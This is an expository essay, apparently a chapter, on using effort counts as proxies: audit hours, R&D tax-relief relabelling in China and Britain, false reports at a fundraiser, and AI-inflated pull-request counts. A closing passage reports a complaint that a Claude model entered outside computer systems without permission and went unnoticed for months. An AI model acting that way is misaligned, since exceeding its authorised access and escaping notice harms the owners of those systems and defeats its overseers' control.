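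| Client | Chance of a serious error before the audit | Chance after 500 hours | Chance after 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Risky | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |

If the auditor spends 500 hours on the safe client and 1,000 on the risky one, the risky client's accounts are still three times as likely to contain an error after the audit. An outsider might conclude that more hours increase the risk of error, although they halve it for both clients.

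Korean investors seem to have treated long quality reviews as a warning. Starting in 2014, audit reports in Korea had to disclose the hours spent on quality review, a second look at the audit team's work. *Investor response to engagement quality review hours* (2024) finds that investors then gave less weight to the earnings of companies with unusually high review hours.

This kind of confounding makes long audits look worse, so it would have hidden the Greek result rather than produced it. But the result could have arisen because honest companies want thorough audits, while managers who intend to manipulate profits look for an auditor who spends little time. *Increasing Audit Effort through the Public Disclosure of Audit Hours* reports that Korean companies with better ratings for environmental, social and governance conduct have longer audits. Caramanis and Lennox's results persisted when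 they controlled statistically for the possibility that hours and manipulation influence each other. Such controls help, but they depend on assumptions about why one company's audit takes longer than another's.

### Later evidence on confounding

Lobo and Zhao (2013), in *Relation between Audit Effort and Financial Report Misstatements*, found that more audit effort went with fewer restatements (public corrections) of companies' annual accounts. Earlier studies had often failed to find this link, partly because auditors work harder for risky clients and partly because researchers had included corrections to quarterly reports, which auditors do not audit. Lobo and Zhao allowed for both problems, but they inferred effort from fees.

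Controlling for a client's risk is also difficult. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* shows in a simulation that a natural approach, controlling for whether the company has restated its accounts before, can bias the result considerably.

A change in effort that has little to do with the client would be better evidence. Such a change occurs when large audit firms inspect their own completed audits. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams can often predict which audit the firm will choose and concentrate their effort on it. The extra effort made a good inspection rating more likely, and some evidence suggested that the client's financial reporting improved that year.

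This handles confounding better than comparing long audits with short ones, because much of the extra work comes from the prospect of inspection. Some confounding remains, because a firm may inspect an audit when the client has become riskier. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi found better reporting only where the firm's inspection programme was effective. At other firms, the extra effort probably went into excessive documentation.

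### Which hours help

Two audits that take the same number of hours can differ a good deal in effectiveness, because it seems to matter when the work is done and who does it. Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024) found in *The Economics of Audit Production* that audits were more effective when teams did more of the work before the final phase. Audits were also more effective when experienced people such as managers and directors spent more time on them, but more time from the lead partner had no such association.

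Long hours can even be a sign of poor organisation. Aobdia's *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* compared large audit firms by the faults the American regulator had found in their internal controls. Firms with more faults spent more hours on each audit for the same fees, and their audits were worse.

Hours may also rise because the task has grown. When Italy adopted international accounting rules, auditors worked longer, but *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours* reports that the link between more hours and lower abnormal accruals weakened. Some of the added time may have gone into applying unfamiliar rules instead of challenging the client's figures.

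### Required hours in Korea

After accounting scandals such as the one at Daewoo Shipbuilding in 2015, Korea went beyond disclosure and introduced standard audit hours for different kinds of company, beginning with the 2019 accounts. Kim and Jeong report that abnormal accruals, measured in absolute value, were smaller in 2019 than in 2018 and shrank more where hours had risen more.

Their evidence is weak. They had no comparison group of companies not subject to the new standard, so anything else that changed in 2019 could explain the improvement. To study the effect of longer hours, they dropped 984 companies whose accruals had become more abnormal and kept 952 whose accruals had become less abnormal. Hours rose by 14 percent on average among the companies they kept, but without the dropped companies they could not test whether longer audits made improvement more likely. For the largest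 companies, the reform also required auditors to audit internal controls that they had previously only reviewed, so part of the increase in hours came from this new duty.

An earlier Korean standard, which was only a guideline, shows another risk. Kim and Jeong describe a 2017 study by Shin and Jeong which found that auditors moved their hours towards the published average each year, so audits that had exceeded it became steadily shorter. More hours were associated with significantly lower abnormal accruals only in audits below the average, which suggests that extra hours above it made little difference. Cutting the longest audits may therefore have done little damage on average, but a company with unusually complicated accounts may have needed the time.

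Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that audit hours rose 38.4 percent after the later reform, while fees rose 84.1 percent. The price of an hour thus rose by about a third, so fees alone would have greatly overstated the extra work. Companies disputed that audits had improved. They argued that auditors might only have stopped accepting less common accounting treatments, which would make accruals look more normal without making the accounts more accurate.

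### Hours that auditors do not record

All these comparisons rely on timesheets that the auditors fill in themselves. Each part of an audit has a time budget. Some staff who exceed it don't record the extra hours, as the model of hidden overtime predicts. Others stay within it by signing off tests they did not carry out. An audit with 500 recorded hours may therefore have taken 600, or taken 500 with some checks skipped.

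Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues review surveys of both practices. In a 1996 British survey, 60.5 percent of auditors cited budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular methods that could lead to a false sign-off. Auditors could give several reasons. Work that seemed unimportant was cited by 41.1 percent and boring work by 30.3 percent, so looser budgets would not remove every temptation. In New Zealand, auditors attributed tight budgets mainly to fee pressure (50.4 percent) and poor planning (26.8 percent).

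Under-reporting can also make the next audit worse. If a team works 600 hours and records 500, the firm may budget 500 for the following year. The next team then has to hide 100 hours, work faster or skip some of the work.

Audit firms have tried paying for reported overtime and telling staff to record all their time, yet surveys up to the early 1990s found under-reporting about as common as before. More recent experiments suggest that some rules help. In *An examination of a pragmatic approach to minimizing underreporting of time*, 130 accounting students did a task under looser or tighter time budgets. A policy on how the firm would use reported time reduced under-reporting, most of all when the budget was tight. But students have no promotion to lose, so the policy may not work on junior auditors. *Using Undisclosed Time Budgets to Reduce the Magnitude of Auditors' Underreporting* finds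 that withholding the budget can also help.

### The American disclosure rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, tried to make some of this information public. According to an analysis by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, the board's 2024 proposal would have been the first to require figures on individual audits as well as whole firms. One proposed figure was the share of total hours that senior staff spent on significant risks and the most difficult accounting judgements (CAQ, 2024). A companion rule would have required audit firms to report more about their fees, finances, leadership and ownership (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Withdraws Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics and Firm Reporting*, 2025).

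Large firms already published voluntary reports on audit quality. Going Concern's *Big 4 Firms Fight Against Metrics That Would Reveal the Workloads* objects that this lets each firm control the data. It quotes a letter about auditors' long hours from Robert Conway, a retired partner of the audit firm KPMG who had also worked at the PCAOB. A 2012 study by Lopez and Peters, which Kim and Jeong cite, provides some evidence that workload matters. It found more abnormal accruals at companies whose audits fell in the busy season. Many hours on one audit may mean thorough checking, but the staff may be tired if each auditor works long hours.

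Many of the largest accounting firms opposed the proposed rules. The American Institute of CPAs warned that they could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies (WICPA, *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics*, 2025). One PCAOB board member, an accountant who cautiously supported the proposal, worried that audit teams would spend time gathering data instead of auditing.

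Under-reporting could also have distorted the share of senior hours. Suppose senior staff spend 80 hours of a 1,000-hour audit, or 8 percent, on the riskiest areas. If junior staff leave 200 of their hours unrecorded, the share rises to 10 percent and senior staff appear to have paid closer attention to the audit. Investors would still have gained information they lacked, particularly for comparing audits at firms that record time in similar ways.

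The PCAOB adopted the final rules on 21 November 2024 and the next day sent them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve the board's rules. The board withdrew them on 11 February 2025, before they had taken effect. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that the board acted after discussions with the SEC, whose outlook had changed sharply under the Trump administration. Both rules stayed on the board's agenda, but according to Ho's *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* (2025), it was unclear whether revised versions would appear in the following four years. The withdrawal left investors with published fees and whatever else the firms chose to disclose.

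### Inspecting a sample of audits again

The PCAOB can also examine finished audits. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the staff, and the firm cannot refuse. They can learn whether the auditor tested the right things and had enough evidence for the opinion, which a timesheet cannot show.

PCAOB staff reported progress in their 2024 inspections, although the overall deficiency rate was still high. They linked the improvement at larger firms to more in-person work, better training of inexperienced staff, closer supervision and stronger central support, little of which would show up in total audit hours.

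*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality* compares researchers' measures of audit quality with two kinds of inspection result. Only restatements, narrowly avoided losses and audit fees agreed with both. The result for narrowly avoided losses supports the Greek finding that companies with shorter audits more often pushed their earnings just above zero. Abnormal accruals did not agree with both, so findings that rely on them deserve more caution.

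Fewer studies compare hours directly with inspection results. Kim and Jeong describe one by Deis and Giroux, who used records from the Texas Office of Education for 1984 to 1989. Audits with more hours did better in quality control reviews. Hours were therefore informative about audit quality in that study, though the comparison cannot show that adding hours to a given audit would have improved it.

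The PCAOB tends to pick audits that are likely to have problems, so its deficiency rate probably overstates the problems in audits as a whole. Inspections that teams can predict understate the problems. Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams cut their effort back to its earlier level immediately after a good rating, so the inspected year looked better than an ordinary one.

Choosing audits at random and without notice would avoid both faults, but a small sample can miss poor audits. If 20 of a firm's 200 audits are poor and inspectors choose ten at random, they have about a one in three chance of finding no poor audit. Firms record hours for every audit, so a regulator could use them to choose some additional cases, such as audits that took far less time than those of similar companies.

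Inspectors who only read the file can still mistake a test that was only signed off for one that the auditor performed. They could repeat a few tests, for example by asking a customer again how much it owed the company at the end of the year. This would take longer than reading the file, but the auditor could not improve the results of the repeated tests by writing excessive documentation.

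## Research spending as a measure of innovation

Research is hard to judge by its results, because a project may take ten years to produce anything worth judging and a good one can fail through bad luck. Governments want companies to do more research than they would choose to do for themselves, because discoveries spread to other firms and companies capture only part of the benefit of their own research, as ITIF (2020), an American think tank, notes. Tax offices cannot observe how hard a company is trying to innovate, so many governments reward an input instead, by cutting taxes for companies that spend money on research.

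Research spending leaves invoices and payroll records, so it is easier to verify than the hours on an auditor's timesheet, but these records are less helpful in showing what the money was for. An engineer's salary looks the same in the accounts whether she spent the year designing a new battery or keeping an old production line running.

### A threshold in Chinese tax law

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines a programme called InnoCom. Since 2008, companies that qualify as high-tech have paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development: 6 percent for small firms (sales below 50 million yuan, or about $7.75 million), 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones (sales above 200 million yuan).

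Suppose a large firm has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million. If it spends 2.9 percent of sales on research, it pays 7.5 million in tax. If it spends another 300,000 yuan, it reaches 3 percent and its tax falls to about 4.5 million. A firm that spends only 2 percent would need to spend another 3 million yuan on research, as much as it would save in tax in a year. It would be much cheaper for that firm to relabel 3 million yuan of office salaries and travel as research.

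Chen and colleagues used tax records for 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year, to count how many firms reported each level of research spending. They found large clusters at the thresholds, a pattern economists call bunching. Small firms bunched only at 6 percent, medium-sized firms only at 4 and large firms only at 3. In 2006 and 2007, when the threshold was 5 percent for all firms, they bunched only at 5. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low taxes before 2008, did not bunch until the reform ended that advantage. It is hard to think of a cause other than the tax cut that would produce all these patterns.

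### Measuring the response

To find out how much the tax cut raised reported research, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what firms would have reported without it. They divided firms into narrow bins by d, the share of sales they reported spending on research, and fitted the equation

number of firms in a bin = β₀ + β₁d + β₂d² + … + γ·R + error,

where R is 1 for bins close enough to the threshold for the tax cut to affect them, and 0 for all others. The terms in d describe a smooth curve, which gives the number of firms to expect in each bin without a tax cut. The method assumes that the tax cut only moves firms around within the affected range, so the firms missing below the threshold should equal the extra firms above it. An invented example shows the idea.

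| Reported research, % of sales | Firms expected | Firms observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 100 | 70 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 90 | 50 |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 80 | 150 |

In the table, 70 firms are missing below 3 percent and 70 extra firms appear above it. If they all moved to exactly 3 percent from the middle of their old bins, the average share rose by about 4 percent. In the Chinese data for 2011, the rise within the affected range was 24.5 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium-sized firms and 10 percent for small ones. Many firms did not respond, including about half of the large firms that could have moved up. InnoCom also requires a special audit, a certain proportion of graduates on the staff and sales of high-tech products. Some firms probably could not meet these conditions or did not find them worth the trouble.

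### Where the extra research came from

Bunching shows that firms changed what they reported, which they could do with or without new research. Chen and colleagues could investigate further because Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, along with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. These other administrative expenses are the easiest for a firm to relabel as research.

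At each threshold, administrative expenses other than research dropped abruptly, by 0.8 percent of sales for large firms, 1.3 percent for medium-sized firms and 1.4 percent for small ones. For a firm with sales of 300 million yuan, 0.8 percent is 2.4 million, about a quarter of the 9 million it must report as research. The researchers found no such drop when they tested each group at another group's threshold, and no sign that firms had taken money from other categories of cost.

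Firms could also have reached the threshold by understating their sales, since the rule depends on research as a share of sales. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. The tax office holds invoices from a firm's customers and suppliers, which makes false sales figures risky. Managers may also have been reluctant to report low sales because others judge their performance by sales.

The drop in administrative costs cannot simply be read as the amount relabelled, because the firms that choose to qualify differ from those that do not. Efficient firms may both do more research and run leaner offices. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides whether to go for the tax cut and, if so, how much of the required research to carry out and how much to fake. Real research is expensive but makes the firm more productive later. Faking it risks a penalty, and the model sets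 the expected cost, per yuan of reported research, at

(e^(ηδ) − 1)/η,

where δ is the share that is fake and η determines how quickly the cost rises. They simulated 30,000 large firms and adjusted η and four other unknowns until the simulated firms resembled the real ones in how much research they reported, how productive they were and how far administrative costs fell at the threshold.

The model fits the data best when η, which sets how steeply the cost of relabelling rises, is about 6.8. At that value, faking one more yuan of research costs over five times as much when a quarter of the reported research is already fake as when none is, so most firms combine a little relabelling with some real research. In the model, only firms that raise their reported research to reach the threshold have a reason to relabel, so the relabelling estimates apply to them and not to all Chinese research.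 On average, 24.2 percent of these firms' reported research was relabelled. The share was below 4.3 percent at one firm in ten and above 42.3 percent at one in ten, and firms with the poorest opportunities for useful research relabelled most. Real research also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median firm.

The main doubt is whether the drop in administrative costs was really relabelling. A firm that had never properly separated its research costs from its office costs might have started to once it had a financial reason. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and most of their results barely changed. But if most of the drop came from better bookkeeping, the relabelled share would be much smaller.

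### Applying the method elsewhere

The same approach can work wherever a reward begins at a known number and the accounts show more than one category of spending.

1. Count how many firms report each value near the threshold. A shortage just below it and an excess just above suggest that firms are responding to the reward.
2. Repeat the count for years or groups to which the threshold does not apply. If firms still cluster at the same number, they may just like round figures.
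3. Look at the categories from which the spending could have come. If research rises by 3 million yuan and office costs fall by 2.4 million, total spending has grown by only 600,000.
4. If the rule uses a ratio, check whether firms have changed the figure they divide by.

The third step requires accounts that show both categories. Outsiders often don't have these, for instance when an AI company starts to count ordinary engineering as safety work. The method also misses exaggeration unrelated to the threshold. If every firm has always counted a tenth of its routine product testing as research, the data will show no jump.

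### Patents after a British tax cut

Britain's tax relief for research provides a clearer test of whether the reported research produced anything. Small and medium-sized companies received more generous relief than large ones, and the government changed the size limits. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2016), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies whose assets were just within the new limit with companies just outside it. The two groups should be nearly identical except for their tax relief, and there was no sign that companies had adjusted their assets beforehand to qualify.

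For every 1 percent that the tax relief cut the after-tax cost of research, companies spent about 2.6 percent more on it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think the response was so large because the companies were smaller and had trouble raising money. They estimate that without the relief, British businesses would have done about 10 percent less research between 2006 and 2011.

On its own, this increase in reported research spending could include relabeled administrative costs, as it did in China. But the companies also filed about 60 percent more patents, according to ITIF's summary of the study, and tests showed no decline in the patents' quality. The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), finds that the effects on research and quality-adjusted patents lasted up to seven years. Other companies working on similar technologies also innovated more.

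Patents are a good independent check because the relief did not depend on them. A company could claim for its office salaries as research without filing a patent, so relabelling alone would not have raised the number of patents. Relabelled salaries are even less likely to have helped other companies innovate.

Some of the extra spending may still have been other costs relabelled as research. According to a summary of the working paper, small and medium-sized companies doubled their research. If spending doubled while patents rose by 60 percent, patents per pound of reported research fell by a fifth. Either relabelling or companies moving from their best ideas to weaker ones could explain the fall.

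### Random audits of British claims

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, first estimated error and fraud in R&D tax relief at £336 million for 2020–21. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) reports that HMRC raised this to £1.13 billion after examining a random sample of claims. For small and medium-sized companies, the estimated share of relief lost rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

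HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes the next round of random audits, which covered claims by small and medium-sized companies in 2021–22. Of these claims, 49 percent were fully correct, 21 percent exaggerated the amount of research, and 30 percent involved no qualifying research. The share of money that companies wrongly claimed varied widely.

| Claims by small and medium-sized companies, 2021–22 | Share of value wrongly claimed |
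|---|---|
| Hotels and catering | 91% |
| Wholesale and retail | 64% |
| Manufacturing | 15% |
| First-time claimants | 64% |
| Companies that had claimed before | 21% |
| Research spending of £50,000 to £75,000 | 53% |
| Research spending above £1 million | 12% |

The figures for some sectors may rest on few audits, but the differences are too large to ignore. They also help reconcile the audits with the rise in patents. The companies in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' study were close to the upper size limit, and probably more like the manufacturer with a £1 million laboratory than the restaurant claiming for the first time. The study also covers an earlier period, when the claims may have been better.

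HMRC estimates that these companies wrongly received 25.8 percent of their relief in 2021–22. That is close to the 24.2 percent in China, but the two figures measure different things because HMRC's includes honest mistakes about what the law counts as research. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of the cases it examined.

The latest estimate is much lower. HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts error and fraud across all research relief at 6.4 percent, or £493 million, for 2023–24, the most recent year with audit results, with a range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent. The comparable rate was 17.6 percent in 2021–22. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) gives a rate of 9.9 percent for 2022–23. Part of the fall may come from a change in how HMRC estimates errors by large companies. Among small and medium-sized companies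 the rate was 11.1 percent, and even the top of its range, 15.5 percent, is far below the earlier figure. HMRC projects an overall rate of 5.3 percent for each of the two years after 2023–24. Britain's National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of error and fraud in research relief.

### When spending is a fair guide to research

A sharp threshold encourages relabelling because the last bit of reported research needed to reach it is worth so much, and a larger tax cut strengthens the incentive. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a 6 percent threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent increased the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. But many claims were also wrong in Britain in 2021–22, when companies had no minimum to reach and could get relief even on research costing less than £10,000. A threshold can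 also help, because the tax office has fewer companies to audit and can check each one more closely. Chen and colleagues find that when relabelling is easy, a threshold may produce more real research than a credit open to everyone, for the same loss of tax revenue.

Vague definitions probably did more damage in Britain. HMRC describes a typical case in which an adviser persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000, of which the adviser keeps £1,600, and a year later the restaurant has to repay the full amount with interest. The owner may have believed the claim was valid. A manufacturer with a laboratory and dedicated research staff is less likely to make this mistake.

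HMRC had about 100 people checking claims for research tax relief in 2020–21 and over 500 by 2024. Since August 2023 companies have also had to describe their research when they claim, and about half of them had not done so before. Claims by small and medium-sized companies had already fallen by 23 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Among companies of all sizes, the value of claims fell most in hospitality and in arts and entertainment, where HMRC would not expect much research. This suggests that many of the lost claims were bad, although stricter checks may also have put off some companies with genuine research.

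Audits can establish whether a company spent its money on research, but not whether it was trying to discover anything useful. Judging that requires measuring a later result that earns the company no tax relief, such as patents, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used.

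## Activity counts: telephone calls and software code

HMRC's staff have to judge whether a restaurant's recipes count as research. An employer who counts telephone calls or changes to a computer program doesn't have to make that kind of judgement, because a machine can log each one as it happens. But the log is a good measure of effort only if each action takes roughly the same amount of work. That can stop being true when people fake the action or a new tool makes it easy.

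### False reports at a fundraising company

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes a field experiment at a company that raised money by telephone from 16 sites. Callers earned more when they reported more successful calls, which tempted them to report donations that nobody had promised. People who promise money often fail to send it, so a missing payment did not prove that a caller had lied. The company therefore called some of the supposed donors again.

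Suppose a caller earns $2 for each donation she reports. If the company catches a false report, she forfeits the $2 and loses another $18 in pay or standing. A false report therefore gains her $2 − $20p on average, where p is the chance of detection, so she has an incentive to lie whenever p is below 10 percent. She gains an average of $1 per false report if p is 5 percent and loses an average of $2 if it is 20 percent.

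In the experiment, management secretly varied how many false reports it appeared to detect. It also kept a fuller record of the false reports, so the researchers could see whether callers lied more when the risk of being caught seemed lower. The simplest economic model, which treats employees as "rational cheaters", predicts that they would.

When detection fell, a significant fraction of the callers made more false reports, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour despite having the same opportunity. Callers who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to increase their false reports. Better treatment might therefore reduce cheating, but the experiment varied only the checks, and people inclined to cheat may also be inclined to think badly of their employer.

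Weaker checks could also lead a manager to rank the callers wrongly, because only some of them lied more. For example, an honest caller with 22 real donations would rank below a dishonest one who reported 25, five of them false.

### Why employers count code

Programmers leave unusually detailed records of their work. Most use a version-control system, which stores every change to a program with its author and date. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review it and merge it into the main program. The team periodically packages the program as a numbered release for users.

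Counting lines of code, commits or pull requests requires no timesheets and works for thousands of people at once. Anyone can do it for open-source projects, because their code is public. But a developer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones may have done the most useful work of the week, and one who spends four days tracing a fault may fix it by changing one line. Counting lines rewards long-winded programming, and counting commits or pull requests rewards splitting one change into several. None of these counts includes design, meetings or the help that senior developers give junior ones.

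Despite these old objections, a count could still be a rough guide to effort among developers doing similar work, as long as they spent much of their time writing code. AI tools that write code have weakened that assumption.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, and by the end of the period it labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

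| | Before the target | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Days active per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

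Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces, though the public target gave them a reason to. Pull requests got longer, and the share that changed ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The timing also fits poorly with gaming, because output hardly changed when the company announced the target. Each developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and then kept rising with use.

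These checks do not show how much the extra code was worth. AI tools may write longer code for the same task. The researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level. Without the company's fault records, they could not tell whether developers were repairing old mistakes or new ones that AI had introduced.

AI also may not have caused the whole increase. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the most enthusiastic may have changed their habits at the same time. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a rise of about 46 percent to AI use at its April 2026 level. Other methods gave average effects of 14 to 42 percent over the whole period after adoption, and one of these estimates was not statistically significant.

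The developers' working time changed much less than their output. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. They averaged about two thirds of an active day per pull request before the target and one third afterwards. Measuring effort by pull requests would have wrongly suggested that they were working twice as hard.

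Pull requests had come to take little working time, but they were not cheap. Monthly spending on Claude Code, an AI coding tool made by Anthropic, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure comes to roughly $20 per pull request.

### Less review for each change

Reviewers still had to check the additional code. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The company was judging its success by the count of merged pull requests, which did not show these changes in reviewing.

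This looks like substitution, but whether quality suffered is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But a design flaw may take years to cause trouble, and a hurried reviewer is less likely to notice that a change needs reversing. Software may also have caught some of the mistakes that human reviewers used to catch.

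Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the company's AI-written ones were about equally likely to get a human review and attracted slightly more comments. The decline more likely happened because there were too many pull requests of every kind for the available reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides broadly similar evidence from AI developers' public code, covering 224 organisations. It uses the share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author as a proxy for human attention. This share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

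A review rate is an activity count too, and it can hide a decline in care. A colleague who clicks "approve" after ten seconds counts the same as one who spends an hour testing the change. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50 percent. The overall review rate therefore fell by less than a quarter, which understated the loss of detailed review.

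### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are a step towards the working software that a company sells. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI further towards that finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers exactly one year earlier, because many who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

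The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a synchronous agent writes code while the developer supervises, and an asynchronous agent completes a task alone. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding synchronous agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding asynchronous ones brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases rose by only 30 percent.

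The contrast between 180 and 30 percent is slightly unfair to AI. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect of asynchronous agents on releases, because these agents cannot release software directly. The comparison is cleaner for synchronous agents alone, which increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

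Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. If the amount of code grows by a factor A while the human work at the next stage stays the same, they calculate that the output of that stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more code, and σ measures how easily code can replace human work. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were one half, twice as much code would raise output at the next stage by 21 percent, and ten times as much would raise it by 26 percent. More code than that would add almost nothing, because the amount of reviewing and testing people could do would already limit output.

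The researchers also looked at whether people used the additional software. The number of new applications rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Total use of new applications in their first three months, judged by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. A larger share of new applications failed to attract even a modest number of users. They may have been worse than earlier applications, or people may need longer to discover them.

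The two studies mostly measured different things, so they disagree less than they may seem to about whether AI made programmers much more productive. He and colleagues counted pull requests, an intermediate step, and had no records of what the company released. The studies' results for pull requests are fairly close. The 65 percent rise on GitHub lies between the company's cautious estimate of 46 percent and its near-doubling after nine months of use. If the company's releases grew as slowly as those on GitHub, it could have met its target and still given customers only a little more software than before.

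The GitHub results come from public projects, so they may not apply to software that companies write for internal use. The estimates for releases cover only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adopting AI. The percentages are averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from four commits to eight and another from 80 to 84, the average increase is about 53 percent, but the total rises by less than 10 percent.

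### What happens to a count when units get cheaper

Effort equals the number of units a person produces multiplied by the effort each one takes, so a count tracks effort only while the effort per unit stays about the same. A developer who writes 20 pull requests at six hours each works 120 hours, as does one who writes 40 at three hours each. An observer who sees only the number of pull requests has to assume how long each one took.

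The fundraising experiment fits the same rule. A real donation took as much persuasion as before, but reporting a false one became less risky, so reported donations could rise without any more persuading. AI reduces the work needed to produce a real pull request. That may be very good for a customer who wants software and doesn't care how long it took, and it is a problem only for someone who uses the number of pull requests to judge how hard people work.

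AI reduces the effort per unit more for some workers than for others, so a count can no longer reliably show who worked hardest in a given month. If the reduction were equal, only comparisons with earlier months would go wrong. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to rule out chance. A manager who ranked developers by pull requests would therefore tend to underrate those who maintained the older code.

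Contributions that take little effort are also a weaker signal of commitment. A stranger who proposed a sensible change to an open-source project used to have to study the code first, so the proposal was evidence of some care. Reviewers do not seem to have become more suspicious. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little responsibility for the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

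Some employers now require employees to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, an e-commerce company that made it "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. AI usage is an even poorer guide to effort than pull requests are. During the months when spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Employees who wanted to look busy could also raise their usage by having an AI tool rewrite the same file repeatedly.

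An observer can partly correct an activity count by periodically remeasuring the effort per unit, for example by asking a random sample of developers to record their hours on each pull request for two weeks. Because tools improve every few months, each measurement would soon be out of date. Counts of research papers or security fixes have the same problem once AI can produce them with little effort. Counting releases instead would help for a while, because they still require a good deal of human work, but it would stop helping if AI learned to test and release software on its own.

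## Counting safety staff and safety papers at AI companies

A software company can examine its own developers' records, but outsiders can see very little of the work an AI company does to keep its models from causing harm. This safety effort includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it not to deceive its users and guarding it against theft, whatever the company calls these jobs internally. So outsiders count the employees who seem to work on safety, or the papers the company publishes about it.

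### Who wants to know

Governments have to decide how far to trust the companies' own controls. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that a Claude model got into outside computer systems without permission in April 2026 and that this went unnoticed for about three months. Investors have an interest too. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale lists 88 risks. The first, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that its models have taken harmful actions nobody asked for.

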